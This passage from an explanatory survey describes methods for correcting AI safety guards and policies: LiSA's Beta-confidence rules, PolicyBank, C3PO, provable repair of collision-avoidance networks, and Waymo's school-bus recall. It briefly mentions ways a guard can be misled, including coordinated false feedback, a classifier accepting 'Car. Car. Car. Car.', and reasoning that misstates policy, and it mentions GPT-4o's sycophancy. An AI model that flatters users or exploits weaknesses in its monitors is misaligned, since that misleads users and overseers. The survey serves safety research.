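A rule that has been right once has a perfect record, and so does a rule that has been right 50 times. LiSA distinguishes them by estimating $\theta$, the probability that a rule will be right about the next case it is used for. Before any reports, the method treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ supporting and $c$ contradicting reports, the probability density of $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^s(1-\theta)^c$, which statisticians call the Beta$(1+s, 1+c)$ distribution. The rule's confidence is the 5 per cent quantile of this distribution, the value that $\theta$ exceeds with 95 per cent probability:

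$$\text{Conf} = Q_{0.05}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\, 1+c)\big).$$

For a rule with $s$ supporting reports and no contradictions, the probability that $\theta$ is below $x$ is $x^{s+1}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a confidence of $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$, which is 0.22 for one supporting report and 0.76 for ten, although both rules have been right every time. In the experiments, the guard received a broad rule only if the rule's confidence was at least 0.55.

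| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Share right | Confidence | Shown to the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | Yes |

Kim and colleagues prove that the expected error rate of any rule that passes is at most $(1 - 0.55) + 0.05$, or 50 per cent. The bound is loose; for example, a rule with five supporting reports and no contradictions has an expected error rate of one in seven. Both figures depend on the reports being a fair sample of the cases in which the guard will later use the rule.

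Local rules are exempt from this test. They exist only where similar cases have opposite labels, so requiring consistent evidence would remove most of them. Instead, the guard receives counts of the supporting and contradicting evidence for each rule.

### A simulated deployment

The team tested LiSA on three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ contain situations in which sharing personal information may or may not be appropriate, and AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for AI agents. For each privacy benchmark, the guard judged 50 cases a day for ten simulated days. AgentHarm had fewer cases, so its simulation ran for five days with 60 cases a day. At the end of each day, LiSA received the right answer for each case the guard had got wrong and updated its memory. The team then tested the guard on separate cases that it never learned from.

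The guard was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rules. The table gives the final-day F1 score, where 1 is perfect, averaged over both decisions, all three benchmarks and five runs. For the last two columns, the program was set to reverse a share of the reported labels.

| What the guard remembers | Correct labels | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
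|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules alone | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules carried over to new cases better than stored examples when the reports were accurate, but inaccurate reports reduced their performance more. A general rule based on a wrong label can affect many decisions, whereas a stored case with a wrong label misleads the guard only about similar cases. The version with broad rules alone is Kim and colleagues' adaptation of an earlier method, ReasoningBank, which normally learns from successes as well as failures. LiSA also did best with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guard.

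With accurate reports, most of LiSA's advantage came from the local rules. Removing them lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the confidence test lowered it only to 0.959, but results varied about twice as much between runs. The confidence test mattered more when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. LiSA scored 0.854 without it, 0.883 when rules were filtered by the share of reports they got right, and 0.917 with the Beta formula.

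The quality of the model that writes the rules mattered about as much as the quality of the reports. When Flash-Lite wrote its own rules from accurate reports, the score fell to 0.915. Writing the rules used about 2,700 tokens per report and happened overnight, so it did not slow the guard's decisions.

### Where the counts mislead

The formula treats each supporting report as a separate confirmation of a rule, but LiSA also counts unrelated reports and can count the same report more than once. It takes a new rule's first counts from the whole day's batch of reports, where any report with the same recommended decision counts as support, whatever its subject. If eight users complain in one day and all want a refusal, each new refusal rule starts with eight supporting reports and a confidence of 0.72, even if only one complaint prompted it. If two of those rules are then merged, the same eight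 reports count twice. One published rule has 170 supporting counts. Some reports were probably counted several times, because no simulation contained more than 500 cases and users reported only mistakes.

Users report only mistakes, so a broad rule gains no support when it leads to the right decision. Robots present a similar problem, because a supervisor who does not intervene may either approve of the robot's action or not be paying attention.

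Random reversals are also a mild test of bad feedback, because real users may share a misunderstanding, or several may want the guard to permit something it should refuse. Five matching reports are enough for a rule to pass the confidence test, and one allowed case and one similar refused case are enough to create a local rule. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reports in real use may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong.

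LiSA was not tested on a live system, and all the benchmarks were in English. Operators can set a higher confidence threshold for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them, which would suit a hospital or a bank. But most surviving rules quickly reached high confidence in the simulations, so the tests could not show how well separate thresholds work.

### Finding the clause that is wrong

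LiSA starts from a guard's mistake, but sometimes a model follows its written policy correctly and the policy itself is wrong. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases with simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The airline's policy offers compensation to certain customers who complain about a delayed flight "and want to change or cancel". The airline meant to compensate these customers whether or not they changed or cancelled, but an agent that follows the text refuses those who keep their booking.

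The researchers found three kinds of gap between written and intended policies. Some written policies give a few examples that an agent mistakes for a complete list, some omit an exception, and some make one thing depend on something unrelated, as in the compensation clause.

In PolicyBank, a second language model reads the conversation and a developer's feedback, then revises the entry for the tool the agent misused, such as the booking cancellation tool. Choi and colleagues tested whether each revision generalised by following the failed task with variations on the same gap. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro on the airline variations.

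| Feedback | Succeeded in one attempt | Succeeded in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| Corrected clause written by a person | 90% | 87% |

A "fail" alone does not show which clause is wrong, and a policy may contain dozens. The developer's explanation supplies much of the missing information. In one example, the developer states that the agent should offer compensation whether or not the customer wants to change the booking, which is nearly the corrected clause. LiSA's users, by contrast, report only the right decision, so its rule-writing model has to infer the reason from the cases.

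Even with explanations, the first revision could be wrong. The airline's insurance clause gave refunds for cancellations due to health or weather. After one failure, the model broadened the clause, and the agent then wrongly refunded a customer who had cancelled voluntarily. A second correction limited refunds to unforeseen reasons. The developers gave accurate feedback before release, so the study does not show how PolicyBank would handle mistaken reports from the public.

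### An instruction applied too widely

A model can apply a correct rule in situations where it doesn't belong. An instruction in the prompt, such as OpenAI's emergency instruction against flattery in ChatGPT, is present in every conversation, so the model has to judge when it matters. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 pieces of feedback that apply only in some situations, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss.

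They gave the feedback to Mistral 7B and calculated two scores. The in-scope score measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with a maximum of 1. The out-of-scope score measures how much the feedback changed replies it was not meant for, and 0 is ideal.

| Method | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
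| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt already included an instruction to use the feedback only where relevant. Prompting the model to reason about relevance first halved the unwanted changes, but also made it ignore relevant feedback. LiSA similarly prompts the guard to check whether each rule applies before deciding. Current models may do this better than a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023.

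C3PO, the method Stephan and colleagues propose, trains the model on the feedback instead. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies and others that only look relevant. For example, if the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular only looks relevant. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pref}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}}).$$

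The first term teaches the model to prefer replies that follow the feedback. The other two, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, train it to repeat its original answers to unrelated prompts ($D_{\text{out}}$) and to the misleading ones ($D_{\text{near}}$).

This gives the correction a clearer scope, although GPT-4 chose that scope. But the correction is now a LoRA patch, so nobody can read it to see where the scope ends.

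### Which parts are symbolic

A maintainer can read each rule in LiSA's memory, see how many reports support it, and reword or delete it. In that sense, the rules are symbolic. The confidence test is ordinary arithmetic. But a neural model writes the broad rules, and another neural network retrieves them by comparing meanings. The guard then decides whether each retrieved rule fits the case and how much it counts. With a ripple-down rule, by contrast, a program checks the condition and gets the same answer every time.

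LiSA keeps the original versions of its broad rules and rebuilds the memory from them every day, so if a maintainer deletes only the finished rule, it may return at the next rebuild. The maintainer would also have to delete the reports behind the rule, partly because the guard also receives similar past cases.

The guard may also keep enforcing a rule that is no longer in its prompt. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested guards on conversations that broke a written policy, after removing from the policy only the rules they broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64 per cent of cases, and in 82 per cent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36 per cent. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy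 from 82 to 74 per cent. These guards seem to rely partly on what they learned in training about unsafe content. Larger models may follow the written rules more closely.

Exceptions make the task harder even for large models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on conversations with policies of about 20 rules each, asking which rules the conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3 per cent when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9 per cent when the policy also used invented concepts. One wrong rule made the whole answer a failure, so the model could often have reached the right overall verdict in the cases it failed. But LiSA's local rules are exceptions of this kind, so a maintainer who adds one depends on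 the guard to combine it correctly with the broad rules.

### A released model that reads its policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that classify text under a policy the operator supplies. Anyone can download the weights, and the larger model runs on a single high-end GPU, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. A video-game forum could write a policy on cheating and change it without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes advice on the wording and length of a policy, since both can affect the result.

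OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to label a text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model did so 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent for the general-purpose model it was built from, and 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning.

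OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reads a written policy, so an operator may give up some accuracy to be able to edit the policy. Reading and reasoning about a policy also takes time. For a similar internal model, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content worth checking, and sometimes lets the check finish after the user has received a reply. The model writes out its reasoning, which helps a reviewer understand a decision, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can misstate the policy.

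### Compiling the rules into code

A developer can turn the rules into a program, so that the neural model no longer makes the final decision. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trace2Policy* at SF Express, a Chinese delivery company whose auditors review appeals over who is liable for damaged parcels. A language model drafted 62 rules from records of two expert auditors at work. The team then refined the rules over eight rounds, each time sorting the errors into missing rules, wrong rules and conflicts between rules, and correcting each underlying cause.

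Some errors came from facts that no written procedure mentioned. The company's software displayed a parcel's current liability code, which a reviewer might have just changed, but the rules assumed it was the original code. Accuracy dropped from 90 to 70 per cent in one round before the team found the problem and based the rule on the reviewer's words instead.

The deployed version was 1,193 lines of Python that never called a language model. A staff member kept extending it over 22 days. On the company's main benchmark, it agreed with the auditors in 79.6 per cent of cases, compared with 69.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with the written rules in its prompt. The comparison overstates the benefit of compiling, because the program also contained the additions made during deployment.

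On that benchmark, 74.6 per cent of the appeals succeeded, so a program that approved everything would have scored the same. On a set of 1,462 cases held back for testing, the code scored 77.3 per cent and approving everything would have scored 76.6. Unlike blanket approval, the code identified some of the appeals that auditors rejected. When the team let a language model decide the cases that no rule covered, accuracy on this set fell to 74.4 per cent and wrongful rejections rose from 59 to 140.

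The code did not carry over well to differently selected cases. On another 139 cases, it scored 74.1 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 with no rules scored 82.7 per cent. Giving Opus the first, unrefined draft of the rules lowered its score to the same 74.1 per cent, apparently because it followed them even on cases it would have judged better without them. A guard that reads rules written from a handful of reports could have the same problem.

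The auditors also saw the program's recommendation before making their own decisions, so they may have agreed with it more often than they would have otherwise. That would inflate the program's measured accuracy. Zha and colleagues call this their most important caveat and propose having some auditors decide without seeing the recommendation.

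## A repair checked by proof and a repair checked by testing

The SF Express team checked its compiled rules by comparing their decisions with auditors' decisions. This could reveal errors only in the cases the team tried. For some small neural networks, a developer can instead prove that a repaired policy meets a requirement on every input in a region, including untested ones.

A common test case for such repairs is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance design for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers replaced large lookup tables with a family of small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and picks one of five advisories, such as which way to turn. An engineer could correct one wrong table entry without changing the others, but a network uses the same weights for every encounter, so correcting its advisory for one can change its advisories for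 others.

### Separating the switches from the values

Many networks, including these, use units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so it both acts as a switch and computes a value. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) introduces a repair method that separates these two roles.

The network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$, with $w = 1$ and $b = -1$, has a single unit that turns on when $x$ is above 1. It outputs 1 for an input of 2, and 3 for an input of 4. The overseers want an output of at least 2 for the first input and at most 4 for the second. Raising $b$ to 0 satisfies both requirements, but the unit then turns on at 0 instead of 1, so the output for an input of 0.8 rises from 0 to 0.8. In a deep network, changing one weight can switch many later units on or off. The output then no longer changes in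 proportion to the weight, which makes an exact search for the smallest repair infeasible for all but tiny problems.

Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore keep two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and decides which units are on. The second computes the values, and the repair changes only this copy. In the example, the unit is still on only when $x$ is above 1, and its output is then

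$$y' = (1 + \Delta_w)x + (-1 + \Delta_b).$$

The two requirements become

$$1 + 2\Delta_w + \Delta_b \ge 2, \qquad 3 + 4\Delta_w + \Delta_b \le 4.$$

Finding the smallest $|\Delta_w| + |\Delta_b|$ that satisfies these inequalities is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Here the answer is $\Delta_w = 0$ and $\Delta_b = 1$, and the output for 0.8 stays at 0. If the developer allowed only $w$ to change, it would have to increase by at least 0.5 to meet the first requirement and by at most 0.25 to meet the second. The solver would then prove that no such repair exists. When fine-tuning fails, by contrast, the developer can't tell whether different settings would have worked.

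For a whole layer of weights, the calculation is

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad A_x\big(N(x) + J_x \Delta\big) \le b_x \ \text{ for every } x \text{ to repair}.$$

Here $N(x)$ is the original output, $J_x$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight, and $A_x$ and $b_x$ express the requirements. Unlike the first-order estimate for a gradient step, this formula is exact because the switches stay fixed.

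The separation can make the output change abruptly. In the example, the repaired output jumps from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes 1, whereas the original rose smoothly. Two nearly identical encounters could therefore get noticeably different scores.

A requirement can also cover a region with infinitely many inputs. Where the same units are on throughout a region, the output is a linear function of the input, so meeting a linear requirement at the corners guarantees meeting it everywhere inside. The program divides the region into pieces, each with a fixed set of units on, and applies the linear program to the corners of each piece. Where two pieces meet, it checks the output from both sides because the output may jump there.

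### A collision-avoidance network repaired in 21 seconds

Earlier work had shown that one ACAS Xu network, with seven layers and 13,350 weights, violated a safety property that allows only two of the five advisories in a certain region. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not repair the whole five-dimensional region, because existing methods could divide only two-dimensional regions of such a network into pieces, so they chose ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. A linear program can't express "either of these two advisories", so at each corner of a piece they required whichever of the two the original network scored higher.

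The method found a repair in the last layer and proved that no change to any other single layer would work. It took 21.2 seconds. The repaired network satisfied the property at every point on the ten slices. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations elsewhere and still gave the right answer for all of another 5,466 inputs that the original had handled correctly. After fine-tuning, the network got 650 of those inputs wrong. Even on points sampled from the slices it was meant to repair, fine-tuning raised the number of errors from 3 to 181.

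In two more experiments, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier for every intermediate amount of fog on 100 pictures, and an image classifier for 752 photographs that such networks often get wrong. For fine-tuning, the table shows the setting that lost less accuracy elsewhere.

| Network | Method | Gain on similar inputs (points) | Accuracy lost elsewhere (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
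| Collision avoidance | Provable repair | 95 | 0 | 21 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | Fine-tuning | 96 | 12 | Stopped after 78 minutes |
| Foggy digits | Provable repair | 43 | 2.4 | 11 minutes |
| Foggy digits | Fine-tuning | 60 | 3.2 | 1.6 seconds |
| Photographs | Provable repair | – | 5.3 | 8 minutes |
| Photographs | Fine-tuning | – | 13.4 | 153 minutes |

On the digits, well-tuned fine-tuning generalised considerably further than provable repair but lost slightly more accuracy. With another learning rate, it lost 31 points. Fine-tuning also never guaranteed the correct answer for amounts of fog between the sampled ones.

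The proof for the aircraft network is also limited, because it covers only flat slices of a five-dimensional space. These slices have no volume, so a real encounter would almost never fall exactly on one. The evidence for other encounters comes from tests, in which 290 violations remained after the repair. The guarantee of a smallest change applies only to the weights, not to behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of a weight change predicted forgetting rather poorly, and the photograph repair led to a 5.3-point drop even though it was the smallest possible for its layer.

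A developer who needs a sharper boundary can add a component that outputs exactly 0 outside a chosen region. For a single input, four ReLUs are enough:

$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x - a + \epsilon) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - b - \epsilon)}{\epsilon}.$$

This function equals 1 between $a$ and $b$, falls to 0 over a margin of width $\epsilon$ on each side, and stays at 0 beyond. Adding $g(x)$ to the original output with $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ raises the output by 1 between 2 and 4 and changes nothing below 1.9 or above 4.1. The boundary is as definite as that of a ripple-down rule, and the correction introduces no jump in the output. But such a correction can't fix similar faults outside its region.

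Network size is a further obstacle. The largest network in these experiments, the photograph classifier, had 727,626 weights, about one ten-thousandth as many as a seven-billion-weight language model. Repairing a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in a language model would give the linear program 16.8 million unknowns. Research has continued on other requirements, such as fairness in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

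### Requirements that nobody can write as inequalities

*Prophecy* (2025) gives the usual form of a property for networks such as ACAS Xu. For every input $x$ that satisfies a condition $A(x)$, the output $F(x)$ must satisfy another condition, $B(F(x))$. "Never turn towards an aircraft within a certain distance" fits this form because distance and direction are numbers the network already handles.

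"Do not flatter" has no comparable $A$ or $B$. $A$ would have to pick out conversations in which a user might want praise, and $B$ would have to distinguish flattery from deserved praise in any wording. A developer could require particular words in reply to particular prompts, but the proof would then cover only those prompts, much as ripple-down rules protect only their stored cases. Using a neural classifier to define flattery would make the requirement precise, but a proof would show only that the classifier accepts the output, and a classifier can accept nonsense, as Dong and colleagues' safety classifier did with "Car. Car. Car. Car."

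A self-driving car that relies on cameras presents the same difficulty. "Remain stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out" is a clear instruction to a person, but nobody can write inequalities over pixel values that describe every school bus. Developers can state the rule formally if another part of the system reports that a bus is present, but the proof would then assume the report is correct.

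### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of one driving around a stopped school bus. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the update.

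Waymo identified the fault in October, decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall on 10 December therefore required no further change to the cars. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

Violations continued, and the Austin school district had documented 19 by early December, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district, in a letter of 20 November, counted five that month after software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, but this can't explain the violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January that the district reported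 in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. By then the district had counted 24 in total. Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating near schools when pupils were arriving or leaving.

"The Waymos were not learning," Travis Pickford of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026). By contrast, he said, about 98 per cent of human drivers did not receive a second citation in the same term. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since one person meets far fewer school buses than a fleet does. But a fleet also differs from human drivers in that a fault in its shared policy can recur in any car that runs it.

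The same violation can recur for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the 12 January incident. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in another state the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the car's judgement about blocking a bus would not have prevented this mistake, because the car's response to what its cameras saw also depended on the worker's answer.

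In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and citations count only recorded violations.

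In the recall report, Waymo says the update stops the system from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for the bus. It does not say whether engineers edited a rule, changed the weight of an objective or retrained a neural network. It also does not describe the "other enhancements" in the same release or the tests that it calls "successful validation". In December the company collected data on the lights of Austin's buses, which suggests that recognising them was part of the problem. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for details of every relevant change since March 2020 and for the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus. Outsiders need the number of encounters to calculate a failure rate from a count of violations.

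### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a repaired policy fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate under which such a clean run would still have a 5 per cent chance satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After n trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is therefore about 1 in 100 after 300 clean trials and about 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. LiSA uses almost the same calculation for a rule that no report has contradicted.

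Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Assuming 3,000 a week, observing 30,000 would take ten weeks, but the company began installing its fix six days after deciding to release it. Simulation can supply trials faster, but the bound then applies to the simulated world. A simulation in which remote assistance always gave the right answer could not have reproduced the January failure.

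Replaying the reported incidents is a useful regression test but gives little information about the overall failure rate. The incidents are not a fair sample of future encounters, since engineers may have designed the repair around them. Even if they were, passing all 19 replays would show only that the failure rate was below about 15 per cent. Repeating one bus-stop scenario 30,000 times with slightly different lighting would not count as 30,000 independent trials.

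The bound also applies only to the conditions and failures that the tests cover. OpenAI's favourable test results for GPT-4o in April 2025 put no bound on its rate of sycophancy, because the release process did not test for it. Attackers can search for the rare prompts that make a language model fail, so a low failure rate in ordinary conversations may offer little protection.

### Correct answers that an update makes wrong

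A negative flip is a case that the old policy handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. If an update repairs $r$ of $n$ test cases and causes $m$ negative flips, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{r - m}{n}.$$

Total accuracy can therefore hide cases that an update broke. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 cases rises from 90 to 92 per cent. The update may have repaired 200 cases and broken none, or repaired all 1,000 earlier errors and broken 800 cases that used to work. The second update is much more worrying for a safety team, since people may already rely on those 800 behaviours.

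The fine-tuned collision-avoidance network is a real example. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested it on equal numbers of inputs that the original network had got right and wrong. Fine-tuning raised overall accuracy from 50 to 92 per cent but caused 650 negative flips. Provable repair caused none in 5,466 tests. If those tests had been independent samples of real encounters, the 3/n bound would put the flip rate below about 1 in 1,800, but the team sampled them for the experiment rather than from flights.

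Developers can look for negative flips by running both versions on the same inputs and checking only those where the outputs differ. This works well when the policy chooses among five advisories. But two versions of a chatbot will word almost every reply differently, so developers need people or another model to judge which differences matter.

### What people see when they check their own correction

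The person who reported a fault may be the first to check the repair, often by trying the same case again. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well this works with 280 participants recruited online. The participants watched an agent move around a grid and corrected its moves in five rounds. The agent gained or lost points for collecting coloured balls and lost points for entering lava. After each round, the program chose, from a set of policies trained in advance, the one that best matched the participant's corrections.

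For one group, the program adopted the new policy automatically and told participants only that the agent had changed. In this group, 74 per cent of the new policies did better on the board where participants had given feedback, but only 65 per cent did better on average across 18 boards. Sincere corrections thus often failed to improve the policy overall.

The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw the policies on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update had not improved the policy, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose the policy that was better overall 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so 42 per cent of the time, worse than chance. All participants had been told that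 updates could make the agent worse.

When an update was an improvement, the familiar board did help people judge its effect there. Those who saw it chose correctly 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who did not. They also rated the board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Similarly, a user who reports the bleach answer and then sees a correct one may be satisfied because they can see the effect of their feedback, without learning whether the assistant now refuses to explain how to store bleach.

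The more successful method would be harder to apply to a deployed system than to the grid. Solomon and colleagues had a known score for every policy on every board, so a program could find the most revealing comparison. Overseers of a chatbot or a robot rarely have such a score. They could look for the largest differences in behaviour instead, but many of those may be harmless. An overseer who sees only the largest difference could reject an update that is better in almost every other case.
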